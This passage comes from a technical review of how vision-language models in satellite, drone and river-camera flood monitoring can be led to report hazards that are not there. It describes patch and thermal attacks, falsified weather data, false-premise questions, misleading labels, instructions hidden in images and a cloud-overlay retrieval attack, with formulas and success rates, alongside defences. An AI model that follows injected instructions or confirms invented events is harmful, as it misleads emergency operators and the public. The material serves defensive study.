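People can make thermal patterns on a much smaller scale. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, attached cold packs to a person's clothes in a grid of curved lines. The packs stay at 24°C for ten hours. An outer garment hid them from view, but they still showed clearly in infrared. The researchers filmed the wearer from 6.2 to 12.6 metres away and report that the pattern misled models in these real scenes too.

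In their digital tests, the same pattern made four encoders mistake a person for something else in 34% to 94% of images. Again, any wrong answer counted, and the answers included a zebra, a giraffe and a frisbee. The attack pushes the image's embedding away from those of ordinary pictures of people but not toward any specific target, so an attacker would need much more control to make a model report a fire.

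### Printed patches in front of a camera

A more common physical attack uses a printed patch, a small picture that someone sticks to a surface in the scene. If x is the original image and p is the patch, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where m is 1 for pixels inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The attacker controls only the pixels inside the patch, and has to plan for a camera that may see it tilted, blurred or in shade. The usual solution is to simulate many such conditions and look for a patch that works well on average:

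minimise over p the average of L(f(T(x′))) over many random transformations T

Here f is the model and L measures how far its output is from what the attacker wants. Each T rotates, rescales or relights the image in a different way. Researchers call this Expectation over Transformation.

Liu, Chen and Hu, in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, used this approach to make VLMs output a chosen sentence. They needed no model weights. Their attack starts from an ordinary picture, such as a dog, and tries small random changes to it. After each one it asks the model a question and checks how close the answer is to the target sentence. It then moves the patch in the direction

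(Σₖ φₖδₖ) / ‖Σₖ φₖδₖ‖

where δₖ is the k-th random change, and φₖ is +1 if the answer was close enough to the target and −1 if it was not. This estimates the gradient by trial and error. It takes up to 10,000 questions, which would be hard to put to a satellite but easy to put to one's own copy of an open model.

The researchers printed their patches, stuck them up and took 100 photographs. Four open VLMs output the exact target sentence in 69.9% to 75.7% of cases. Printing and photographing a patch weakens the attack only a little, since the rates for the same sentences were about 7 to 14 percentage points higher in digital tests on everyday photographs.

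Neither of the two target sentences in the camera test, "I don't know" and "I want to destroy the whole world together", describes a scene. The digital tests included two that do, "A photo of a cat" and a sentence about a view over mountains. Attacks aimed at these two succeeded 80% to 88% of the time, so a false description may not be much harder to induce than an odd remark. But the models tested, such as LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2, are now old.

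The paper doesn't report the camera's distance or angles, but the simulated conditions give some idea of what the patches could tolerate. During training, the software rotated them by up to 30 degrees in either direction and changed their size by up to 15%, which corresponds to moving the camera slightly nearer or farther. One example shows a desk with a monitor and keyboard. Training under these conditions prepares the patches well for a webcam but poorly for a camera in orbit. Tests of written signs have also used short distances, 1 to 2.5 metres in *Devil in the Lens* (2026) and 1 to 5 metres in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026).

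Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) come closer to a false hazard report in *PhysPatch*, a driving study in which they tried to make VLMs report a nonexistent stop sign. They showed each model 992 street scenes without a stop sign and asked it to describe the main object likely to influence the car's next decision. With a patch covering about 1% of the picture, GPT-4o reported a stop sign in 40.3% of scenes, GPT-4.1 in 26.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 14.5%. None of the three reported one in the unaltered pictures.

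These fully count as induced false reports, and the attackers prepared the patches using only CLIP surrogates. A defence designed to find and remove patches lowered the rate on GPT-4o to 16.8%. These rates are for patches added digitally, but Guo and colleagues also tried printed patches in ten real road scenes, and show one in which the model gave the intended answer. This shows that printed patches can work, but ten scenes are too few to estimate how often they do.

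Researchers still normally test patches digitally. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) acknowledges that its mostly digital tests do not fully account for sensor noise, lighting or camera angle. All three problems are likely to be worse when the camera views the scene from above.

### Tests from the air

Researchers have tested printed patches in aerial images, though mainly to hide vehicles from object detectors, and the early results conflict. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) reports that patches on and around cars worked, but how well depended on the light, the weather and the distance to the camera. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that printed patches in a desert were "entirely ineffective"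 and suggests that people may have overstated the real-world threat.

Two studies from 2026 help explain the disagreement. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed patches about 1.2 metres long and laid them on the roofs of three real cars. They also tried strips of paper around the cars. They filmed more than 7,000 frames from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. They designed the patches with full access to the detector, YOLOv3.

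In digital tests, the strips worked best, cutting the detector's confidence that a car was there by 85.5%. Outdoors, the roof patches did better. In the street scene, they lowered average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal value, while the strips lowered it to only 43% or 75%. In the car park, one roof patch in sunlight lowered it to only 75%. An attacker who chose a design by its digital score would therefore have picked the wrong one for outdoor use. Simulating rain, fog and snow during the design process didn't help.

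Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how quickly such an attack fades with height. They first printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out what their printer could reproduce, and then designed a two-metre decal for vehicle roofs using only those colours. These are the simulated success rates against a model that marks which pixels belong to vehicles, with the camera looking almost straight down:

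| Height of the camera | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 3.6% |

The decal's success also depended on the camera's angle. Across all heights, it succeeded 28.9% of the time when the camera was within 10 degrees of straight down, and never when the camera was more than 60 degrees from straight down.

The team then printed the decal, stuck it to two die-cast model cars, and photographed them from distances that matched real heights. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the attack never succeeded. That does not prove a success rate of zero. With no successes in n attempts, the highest rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

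1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 13.3% for n = 21. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the experiment was too small to show whether the decal fails in reality or just works rarely. Shrestha and colleagues are careful to make this point themselves.

They also compared their results with those for a plain object of the same size. Between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof. This matters for false reports because a patch that hides a car works partly by covering it, which doesn't help someone trying to make a flood appear.

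A pattern works better if it has to fool only one view. For 24 of the simulated images, Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate decal for each image, still in printable colours. These succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the decal meant to work everywhere. The test did not simulate printing the tailored decals, so 100% is an upper limit. An attacker could tailor a pattern to a fixed river camera, which views the same bank every day. This would be harder with a satellite, because the sunlight, the haze and often the angle change between passes.

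These aerial tests used detectors or pixel-marking models, not VLMs, and were designed to hide things. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) also tests patches meant to hide aircraft. No one seems to have physically tested whether something on the ground can make a VLM falsely report a flood in an aerial image.

### How large a pattern would have to be

The more ground each pixel covers, the larger a pattern has to be. The Sentinel-2 satellites record visible light at 10 metres per pixel. If the software doesn't resize the image, each 14-by-14-pixel patch in Gemma 3's encoder covers a square 140 metres wide, or nearly 2 hectares. Some CLIP encoders, including the surrogate in AirflowAttack, use 32-by-32-pixel patches, which would each cover a square 320 metres wide, or about 10 hectares.

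The next table compares this with other cameras. The figure for the river camera is an assumed value for a camera that looks at a nearby bank.

| Camera | Ground covered by one pixel | By a 14-pixel encoder patch | By a 32-pixel encoder patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 140 m | 320 m |
| Sharp commercial satellite | 50 cm | 7 m | 16 m |
| Drone simulated by Shrestha and colleagues | 5.6 cm | 78 cm | 1.8 m |
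| River camera | 1 cm | 14 cm | 32 cm |

An attacker doesn't have to fill a whole encoder patch, but any detail much smaller than a pixel disappears. Shrestha and colleagues express this as

ρ = Rg / s

where R is the number of dots along one side of the printed pattern, s is the length of that side, g is the ground covered by one pixel, and ρ is the number of dots that fall within one pixel's width. Their decal had 256 dots along two metres, so at 5.6 cm per pixel about 7 dots fell within each pixel's width, and the sensor averaged away the finest detail. The decal was still about 36 pixels wide.

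At 10 metres per pixel, the same decal would be a fifth of a pixel wide. It would cover 4% of that pixel's area and make it slightly lighter or darker. To be 36 pixels wide again, it would have to measure about 360 metres on each side. The patches in *PhysPatch* covered only 1% of the picture, but 1% of a full Gemma 3 image at this resolution is a square nearly 900 metres wide.

Resizing makes things harder still. If the software shrinks a 44.93-megapixel image to fit Gemma 3's input, each pixel stands for about 7.5 original pixels in each direction. An encoder patch then covers a square about a kilometre wide. Tiling avoids this, and so does a sharper camera. At 50 cm per pixel, an encoder patch is about the size of a small roof, and someone could plausibly print a pattern to cover that. The pattern would then have to work through the atmosphere from hundreds of kilometres away, whereas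 the simulated decal had nearly stopped working at 60 metres. (A satellite's long lens makes up for much of the distance, so pixel size is a better guide than height.)

A resolution of 10 metres per pixel rules out finely detailed patterns more than large, plain areas. An irrigated field can look like a flood at that resolution without any added pattern. Irrigating a field on purpose to get a flood report would be closer to staging a scene than to exploiting a weakness of the encoder, because a careful person looking at the same image might well make the same mistake.

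A river camera is a far easier target than a satellite. It is close to the scene and pointed at the same view all day, and an attacker can walk into that view with a printed sheet. The evidence from printed patches is therefore much more relevant to cameras on bridges and drones than to satellites. If a flood service uses both satellite and camera images, an attacker would probably start with the cameras on the ground.

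### False measurements

Some instruments report numbers instead of pictures, and someone who controls one can falsify its readings without placing anything in the scene. The best evidence that this could fabricate a hazard is *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025), which describes an attack on GenCast, Google's AI weather model. Unlike a VLM, GenCast takes in numbers such as temperature, wind and pressure and predicts their later values.

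Weather services collect readings from ground stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and nearly a hundred satellites. They combine these readings with a recent forecast to estimate the state of the atmosphere at points on a global grid, a process called data assimilation. In this study the grid had 65,160 points and more than 5 million values. GenCast uses the two most recent states to predict the next one, then uses its own predictions to forecast further ahead.

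The attacker adds small changes δ to both of those states and solves

minimise A(f(Xᵗ + δᵗ, Xᵗ⁻¹ + δᵗ⁻¹)), with the changes to each variable averaging zero and having a standard deviation of at most ε

Here Xᵗ is the current state of the grid, Xᵗ⁻¹ is the one before it, f is the forecast, and A is a score that falls as the forecast approaches what the attacker wants, such as a storm over London. The budget ε limits how much the changes vary across the grid, whereas in the pixel attacks it limited each value separately. Differentiating through all 40 steps of a GenCast prediction would take too much computation, so the researchers approximated them with two.

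They chose 100 places at random from the world's largest population centres and tried to create false forecasts of extreme wind, heat and rain there two days ahead. They measured the added noise as an increase over the usual error in the estimated weather. On average, an increase of about 0.08% was enough to push wind or temperature past the threshold for an extreme event, and less than 0.05% was enough for rain. At the highest level they allowed, 0.25%, the attack added 111 km/h to the predicted wind speed, 24.6°C to the temperature or 221 mm to the rain over 12 hours.

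According to the abstract, the attack alters fewer than one in a thousand observations, roughly what one compromised satellite would allow. In the experiments, though, the limit applies to the size of the noise, so the attack can slightly change every value on the grid. The study therefore doesn't show that someone could fabricate a storm by falsifying one reading in a thousand.

Imgrund and colleagues changed the finished grid after data assimilation, so their attack also skips a step that could be difficult in practice. Someone who controlled a satellite could change only its raw readings, which assimilation would mix with readings from elsewhere before GenCast used them. The researchers allow for this by keeping the noise far below what they estimate one satellite contributes, but they did not run false readings through a real assimilation system. As with AirflowAttack, the changes look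 plausible, but this does not show that anyone could produce them. The attacker also needs GenCast's weights, though leading AI weather models are generally open.

Weather forecasts may be unusually easy to attack in this way, because each prediction feeds into the next and a small change has two days to grow. In a VLM that describes a single image, a change doesn't build up like this. But even under ideal conditions for the defender, the researchers detected fewer than 3.1% of the changes in the weather attack.

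A false rain forecast could make a VLM's false flood report more convincing, because an operator who compared the two would find that they agreed. The forecast would not itself make the VLM detect water in the dry town, so someone would have to attack both systems, or fake the forecast and wait for the VLM to make an ordinary error.

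## Misleading words in the image or in the question

A misleading sentence is the easiest way to get a false flood report. Unlike the attacks described so far, it doesn't require a computer search, a printed pattern or control of an instrument, and the person who writes it doesn't have to know which model will process it.

The misleading words can be in the question, as when someone asks "How deep is the flooding?" about the picture of the dry river town. They can be a visible label on the picture, such as a caption that mentions a flood. They can also be an instruction telling the model what to write, written in the picture too faintly or too small for most people to notice.

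### Questions that presume a flood

The question "How deep is the flooding?" has a false premise if the town is dry, and the model should correct it. A model that answers "about one metre" has reported a flood that did not happen.

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much wording matters by using different questions about the same everyday photographs. For each of 258 photographs, an AI model picked an object that was there and a similar-looking one that was not. For a photograph showing a newspaper but no magazine, the neutral question was "Is the magazine in the image?" and the presuming question was "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" A reply to the presuming question counted as correct if it said there was no magazine, or at least did not accept that there was one. The researchers also asked presuming questions about absent, unrelated objects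 that did not resemble anything in the picture.

The table gives the share of correct answers for six of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Neutral question, similar object | Presuming question, similar object | Presuming question, unrelated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.8% | 74.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.6% | 58.1% | 81.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.2% | 51.2% | 86.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 67.1% | 28.3% | 60.1% |
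| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 75.6% | 19.0% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 62.8% | 1.9% | 19.4% |

Average accuracy on the similar objects fell from 77.8% with the neutral question to 43.5% with the presuming one, across all the models, including five that the researchers also ran in a reasoning mode. The models had little trouble reading the pictures, as they were right 97.4% of the time when asked whether the real object was present.

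The Gemma 3 rows matter most here because NAVI-Orbital ran a Gemma 3 model in orbit. When asked neutrally, the smallest version correctly said the object was missing for 162 of the 258 photographs. When the question assumed the same object was there, it rejected that false premise for only 5. So the model could often tell that the object was missing, but the wording of the question made it answer as if it were there.

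Floods resemble the harder case in this test, because a riverside town usually contains something that looks a bit like a flood. The river itself or a wet field could have the same role as the newspaper. But the last column shows that the smallest Gemma 3 accepted the premise about four times in five even when nothing in the picture resembled the object. If it did the same with floods, an operator who asked "How deep is the flooding?" about all 9,990 dry scenes in the earlier example would get about 8,000 false reports instead of 200. The operator would soon notice that many false reports, but a mistake caused by a single presuming question about one town would be much harder to spot.

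Wang and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning. In the newspaper example, Qwen3.5-Plus first described "a newspaper or a large magazine", then reported the magazine's location without mentioning that it might be a newspaper. Another question was whether the license plate was to the left or the right of a street sign. In its reasoning, the model identified that there was no license plate but concluded that it still had to answer. It then used a nearby sign in place of the plate and answered that the plate was on the right. Anyone who read the reasoning would have caught this error, but a satellite that sends down only the answer would leave the reasoning out.

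Switching on reasoning mode lowered average accuracy on presuming questions about similar objects from 60.9% to 40.2% across the five models tested with and without it. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors were on pictures where the same model had answered the neutral question correctly. The most common error was treating the real object as evidence for the missing one, as a model might cite the river as evidence of a flood.

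These are everyday photographs. A language model graded the answers, though it agreed with people on 95.5% of a sample of 200. The presuming questions mostly offered a choice between two wrong answers, which pushes a model harder toward a false answer than an open question would. But even an open question like "How deep is the flooding?" leaves no obvious room to answer "there isn't any".

Questions can mislead people in a similar way. Wang and colleagues took their idea from the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed in 1975 that people are more likely to say they saw an object if an earlier question presupposed it. An analyst who has read the question "How deep is the flooding?" may therefore misjudge whether the answer makes sense.

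A question can also mention the false premise in passing while asking about something else, as in "Which roads can rescuers use to reach the flooded town?" In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) built a large set of such questions about everyday photographs. The premises covered 13 categories, including which objects are present, how many there are and the type of scene. Qwen2.5-VL did best of the four models they tested without special training, but only 70.9% of the premises it accepted as true were true. That figure depends on the mix of true and false premises in the test, so it isn't the chance that the model would accept a false premise about a flood.

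### One invented detail

A false premise can appear in the background information as well as in the question. In August 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a study of this in *Communications Medicine*, using medical text without images. They wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to leading language models. The Mount Sinai medical school, where most of the work took place, reported in *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* that the models routinely elaborated on the invented detail and confidently explained conditions that do not exist. Medical Economics (2025) put the highest rate of such responses at 83%.

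The researchers then added one line to the prompt, warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. This cut the errors nearly in half.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that the newer GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on the same test, adopting or elaborating on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53%. A single warning prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. It seems GPT-5 could usually recognise that the detail was invented but didn't question it unless prompted. Both models are now more than a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

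For satellite images, the equivalent would be a prompt such as "After last night's dam failure, describe the damage in this town", when no dam has failed. The prompt puts one false claim in an ordinary request. The comparison with medicine is loose, because a VLM has a picture to check the claim against and Omar's models did not. Having the picture should help, but the *PVFH-Bench* results suggest that models often fail to check the claim against it.

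### False labels in the picture

A typographic attack puts misleading text in a picture to change how a model interprets it. In the classic example, from 2021, researchers stuck a handwritten label on an object and CLIP classified the object as whatever the label named. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of such attacks on household robots, quotes those researchers' description of this behaviour as "reading first, looking later".

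The same paper summarises later work on how CLIP processes written words. Certain attention heads (parts of the encoder that control which patches influence which) pass information about the words to the token that represents the whole image, just before CLIP compares the image with captions. A written "flood" can therefore move the picture's embedding toward the caption "a flooded town", as pixel attacks do with thousands of tiny changes. Both small and large versions of CLIP have this weakness. SCAM, a collection of real photographs with misleading labels, lowered the accuracy of 99 models by 26% on average.

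*Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) gives evidence that a misleading label works partly through the meaning of its words, not just by covering part of the picture. It tested VLMs that judge whether a picture is real or AI-generated, and compared the effects of adding random characters, a false label or a written instruction. Random text caused some errors, but labels and instructions consistently caused more, even though the instruction had the same length and appearance as the random text. A few words added to a forged picture of a flood might therefore get it past a VLM that an operator uses to screen for forgeries.

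The most relevant test for false event reports comes from surgery. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) gave four VLMs ten video clips of a patient bleeding and ten without bleeding, then added text to the clips that claimed the opposite. The table shows how often each model was right.

| Model | No bleeding, clean clip | No bleeding, text claims bleeding | Bleeding, clean clip | Bleeding, text denies it |
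|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 67% | 100% | 77% |
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 97% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73% | 20% | 100% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70% | 3% | 100% | 42% |

The second column of figures shows something close to an induced false report. Qwen2.5-VL was wrong on about 30% of the clean clips without bleeding, and on about 97% of them once the text claimed there was bleeding. In all four models, text that falsely claimed bleeding lowered accuracy by at least as many percentage points as text that falsely denied it. Twenty clips are too few for precise rates, but effects this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

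It also made little difference whether the misleading text was in the prompt or in the video. Across all eight surgical tasks in the study, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 21% when the text came with the prompt, and to 16% when it appeared throughout the video. Text that appeared in only part of a video usually did less harm. A satellite image is a single frame, so any text in it is comparable to text shown throughout a video.

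In another test on the clips with bleeding, Zhang and colleagues made the false statement look like the information that surgical equipment displays on screen. This lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%, as much as the obvious version did. It had much less effect on the two Gemini models, which still got 90% and 93% right. Shared satellite pictures often carry a strip with the date, the coordinates and a short title, and a false title would look ordinary there.

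A model's explanation is an unreliable check on its verdict, because false text can distort both. Zhang and colleagues had the models assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before judging whether there was bleeding. The false text made these assessments less accurate too, so the models backed wrong verdicts with wrong observations. With the false text present, this step-by-step prompt had a mixed effect on the verdicts, raising Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowering o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

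All of this assumes that someone can add text to the image file. Writing on the ground is far harder, because the letters must span enough pixels to be legible in a satellite image. In tests of text meant to get past safety rules, *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that 6-pixel type had almost no effect. Letters of that size would be 60 metres tall at Sentinel-2's 10 metres per pixel, but only 3 metres tall at 50 cm per pixel. At the finer resolution, larger letters that are readable could fit on a large roof, if the image isn't shrunk before it reaches the model.

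Drones fly low enough for their cameras to capture legible text on ordinary signs. *CHAI* (2025) describes signs whose wording misled VLMs used for emergency drone landing, driving and aerial object tracking. The success rate reached 93%. Printed signs also worked on a small robotic vehicle. The attack searches for effective wording, so it takes a little more effort than a plain caption, and it aims to change a decision rather than to make a model report an event. It still suggests that a flood service that uses drones or river cameras needs to account for writing in the scene.

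### Instructions hidden in the picture

Text in an image can act as a label that gives the model false evidence or as an instruction that tells it what to do. *QuISE* (2026) notes both uses in its review of earlier attacks. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in data so that a model treats them as if they came from its operator. It works because a VLM has little besides its training to determine which words it should obey.

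The best-known test with images used 18 medical images, including liver scans, photographs of skin cancer and microscope slides, all showing a confirmed malignant lesion (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, *Nature Communications*, 2025). The prompt was "Describe this image". The researchers added an instruction to name the organ but say that it looked healthy, either in the written prompt, in the image or in another image shown just before it. Some of the text was large and clear, some was close to the background colour, and some was tiny.

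Across 594 attacks, none of which required access to the models' weights, the instruction raised the share of lesions that the models missed. GPT-4o missed 22% without the instruction and 89% with it. The rate rose from 41% to 92% for Reka Core, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5.

The attack made models leave out a lesion that was there, which is the opposite of inventing an event. Every image showed a lesion, so the study couldn't test whether an instruction would make a model report cancer in a healthy patient. Leaving something out may be easier, because "the organ looks healthy" needs no supporting detail, whereas a false lesion needs a place and a size. In the surgical study, though, inventing an event was no harder than hiding one. For satellite images, Clusmann's result corresponds to a missed flood, and the surgical result is the better guide to a falsely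 reported one.

Text made faint or tiny to hide it misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as easily as clear text did. The Claude models were harder to mislead with faint text. Claude 3's rate of missed lesions fell from 69% with clear text to 14% with faint text, and Claude 3.5's fell from 58% to 33%. Resizing and compression might well erase faint text on a satellite image.

Putting the instruction in the preceding image did less harm overall, but it showed that a model can carry words over from one image to the next. This would affect an onboard system that processes a series of images in one conversation, but not one that starts afresh with each image.

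*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such studies, classes both this study and Omar's as not mimicking real-world use because they rely on intentional misrepresentation. This is a fair objection to using them to estimate how often doctors will get wrong answers in normal work. It matters little here, because someone who wants to induce a false report will misrepresent things on purpose.

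### Who writes the satellite's question

Operators can retarget NAVI-Orbital with a new prompt, and *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection* (2026) applies the same idea to models that inspect other spacecraft. Changing the prompt is convenient because engineers can't easily replace much else once a satellite is in orbit, but people rarely test a new prompt before they send it.

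ScienceAlert gives "find me all the railway hubs in this country" as an example of such a prompt. This harmless-sounding request presupposes that the country has railway hubs, just as "Find me all the flooded towns in this valley" presupposes that the valley has flooded towns. Loft Orbital's Sarah Preston told ScienceAlert that the company wants "a marketplace of AI agents" to help satellites work together. Some questions would then come from other software, which may pass on a false premise it picked up elsewhere.

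To change the prompt directly, an attacker would need an operator's account or access to a program that handles the prompt on its way to the satellite. Clusmann and colleagues note that a malicious browser extension could alter a hospital's prompts as staff send them. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* adds systems that fetch documents, plug-ins, and software that connects other programs, any of which could insert text without the user knowing. None of these attacks involves the camera or the model. A satellite operator's command link is probably much better protected than a hospital's web browser, but a customer website that accepts typed requests may not be.

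An attacker may not have to touch the prompt. Suppose an attacker phones the flood service and reports that the river town is under water. The duty officer then asks the model, "How deep is the flooding in the town?" The model answers "about one metre", and the officer takes this as confirmation of the call. But the question already assumed that the town was flooded, so the model may have given a depth without using any evidence from the picture.

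An officer who misheard the name of the town could type the same question without anyone trying to deceive them. That would be an ordinary error rather than an induced false report, but the prompt, the picture and the false report would be identical. A defence against careless wording therefore also protects against this attack, and is worth having even if no one attempts it.

Follow-up questions carry more risk than the standing prompt. Engineers can test a standing prompt on thousands of old scenes before they upload it. But an operator who questions NAVI-Orbital's dialogue agent about a result makes up the wording on the spot, often when something already seems wrong.

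### Neutral questions and a way to say no

The easiest defence is to ask whether there is a flood before asking anything about it. The results in *PVFH-Bench* suggest how much this would help. If software had always asked the neutral question first and stopped when the answer was "no", the smallest Gemma 3 would have avoided the false premise for at least 162 of the 258 photographs, instead of 5. It would still have gone wrong on up to 96, so neutral wording prevents the errors caused by the question but not the model's ordinary errors.

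The neutral question has to be a separate request. If the operator asks "Is there a flood, and if so how deep is it?", the model may write about depth because the question mentions it. Nobody seems to have measured this for floods, but it would be easy to test. The software also has to keep the rumour out of the first question. "We have had reports of flooding here. Is there a flood?" ends with a neutral question, but the sentence before it still suggests a flood.

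Another remedy is to include an explicit answer option for when the event is absent. The license plate example shows why this might help. Qwen3.5-Plus had detected that there was no plate, and chose between left and right only because the question offered no other answer. A flood detector could choose from "flood", "no flood" and "cannot tell". None of the studies here measured the effect of adding such an option by itself.

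The closest measurements are of warning sentences, and their effects vary widely. A warning cut errors nearly in half in the original medical study and by almost nine tenths for GPT-5. In the remote-sensing test by Zhou and colleagues, a similar warning raised Qwen2-VL's score by only about four percentage points. That score covers many kinds of question, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, Qwen2-VL's modest gain is probably the better guide, because it is much closer than GPT-5 to the kind of model that fits on a satellite.

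The wording of the "no" option may also matter, because models trained like CLIP tend to ignore negation. *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images*, a review, gives the example that they treat "liver without tumor" much like "liver with tumor". If a detector compares a picture of a flooded town with captions, "a town with no flood" could score almost as high as "a flooded town", so "a dry town" would be a safer choice. The review also describes BiomedParse, which uses a separate component to check whether the object is present. A flood service could do the same with an ordinary water-mapping program, which takes no prompt and so isn't affected by how one is worded.

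Training can teach a model to question premises, but the gains so far are small. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to analyse the premise before answering, rewarding it for sound reasoning as well as for the right answer. Its overall score rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. When the model called a premise false, it was right 84.0% of the time before training and 86.2% after. In the remaining cases, it rejected a true premise. In a flood service, that mistake would mean dismissing a real flood, so anyone who uses a warning or training to make a model more sceptical should test it on flooded towns as well as dry ones.

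### Keeping data apart from instructions

The natural remedy for hidden instructions is to make the model describe whatever is in the picture but never obey it. Clusmann and colleagues suggest enforcing a strict prompt structure to do this, but they did not test it. They did test a prompt that told the models to answer ethically, which reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not significantly help the other three models.

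They also tried a second copy of the model as a supervisor, which received the first answer, checked the image for malicious content, and could replace the answer with its own. This did not protect Claude 3, GPT-4o or Reka Core either. A supervisor of the same kind reads the same hidden text, so it can follow the same instruction. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the surgical study found all four of its models vulnerable, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model did occasionally warn that the text on the video didn't match the footage, as an operator would want it to do every time.

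Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not eliminate false labels, because a label is data. A model that obeys only its operator may still accept the caption "Flooded district" as true. For robots, which often need to follow signs, *CHAI* proposes that the machine judge whether an instruction makes sense given its surroundings and task, which filtering prompts alone would not achieve.

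Misleading text is easier to keep out of satellite images than out of surgical ones. A surgical display always shows text, but raw satellite images have none added, and at 10 metres per pixel almost nothing on the Earth's surface is legible. An onboard system could therefore pass the camera's pixels straight to the model without a caption. Ground software, which may receive pictures from outsiders, could look for text and either blank it out or send the picture to a person. Blanking would also remove the date and place name, but the operator can supply those from the satellite's own records.

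## False evidence from retrieved documents and forged sources

Misleading words can also reach a model through documents the system retrieves. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first looks for documents related to the picture or the question, such as past disaster reports, and the VLM then answers using them. This should prevent some ordinary errors. For example, a record of a reservoir beside the river town would explain water that otherwise looks like a flood. But retrieval also gives an attacker another way to try to cause a false flood report, by corrupting those documents.

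### Clouds that fetch the wrong documents

In May 2026, *From Clouds to Hallucinations* introduced CloudWeb, an attack that adds clouds to a picture so that a RAG system fetches documents about weather. The system has a library of short texts about overhead scenes. A CLIP-type model, called the retriever, turns the picture and the texts into embeddings, and the system fetches the texts with the highest cosine similarity to the picture. For the dry town, the fetched texts might describe houses along a river. The VLM receives the picture, the question and the top three texts.

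The attacker changes only the picture. Leaving out a final clipping step, the altered version is

x′ = (1 − αM) · [(1 − β)x + βC] + αM · C

Here x is the original picture, C is the colour of the cloud, and M is a mask that is near 1 where the cloud is thick and 0 where there is none. The number β controls a thin haze over the whole picture, and α sets how opaque the clouds are. Two more numbers control the severity of the weather and the softness of the edges, and a random seed sets the shape of the clouds. The attacker therefore adjusts five numbers, compared with 150,000 or more in a pixel attack.

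To choose those numbers, the attacker generates a few overlays, scores them, and mixes the best ones to make new candidates. A good score means that the picture has moved toward the weather texts and away from texts about the real scene. One part of the score deals with the ranking itself:

average of max(0, μ − cos(x′, t) + cos(x′, s)) over weather texts t and scene texts s

This part of the score is zero once every weather text beats every scene text by a margin μ of 0.02. The ranking matters because a weather text that rises only from 500th place to 20th never reaches the VLM. Other parts of the score keep the clouds smooth and their coverage close to 18% of the picture. The search takes about 43 seconds per picture on one graphics card.

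The researchers tested five retrievers on 700 pictures, 100 from each of seven collections. The table gives the share of pictures for which at least one weather text reached the top five results.

| Retriever | Unaltered picture | Random clouds | CloudWeb, tuned on this retriever | CloudWeb, tuned on GeoRSCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRSCLIP | 0.7% | 5.6% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP, larger version | 0.9% | 15.3% | 39.3% | 32.9% |
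| OpenCLIP | 0.4% | 3.6% | 19.9% | 26.9% |
| OpenAI CLIP, smaller version | 0.9% | 4.3% | 12.9% | 23.3% |
| RemoteCLIP | 0.9% | 1.1% | 8.6% | 18.1% |

On GeoRSCLIP, a version of CLIP for remote sensing, the rate rose from 0.71% to 43.29%, or 303 of the 700 pictures. Similarity to weather texts rose by 0.042 on average and similarity to scene texts fell by 0.019. Such small changes are often enough when many texts have nearly the same score.

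The last column matters most for an attacker who doesn't know which retriever an operator uses. Overlays tuned on GeoRSCLIP worked on all four other retrievers, and on three of them they worked better than overlays tuned on the target retriever itself. Tuning on a different retriever weakened the attack in only one case, although the paper describes transfer as weakening it. Transferred overlays probably did better because the search tries fewer than a hundred overlays per picture and often misses the best one. Compression doesn't remove the effect either, because the cloud overlays are large and smooth.

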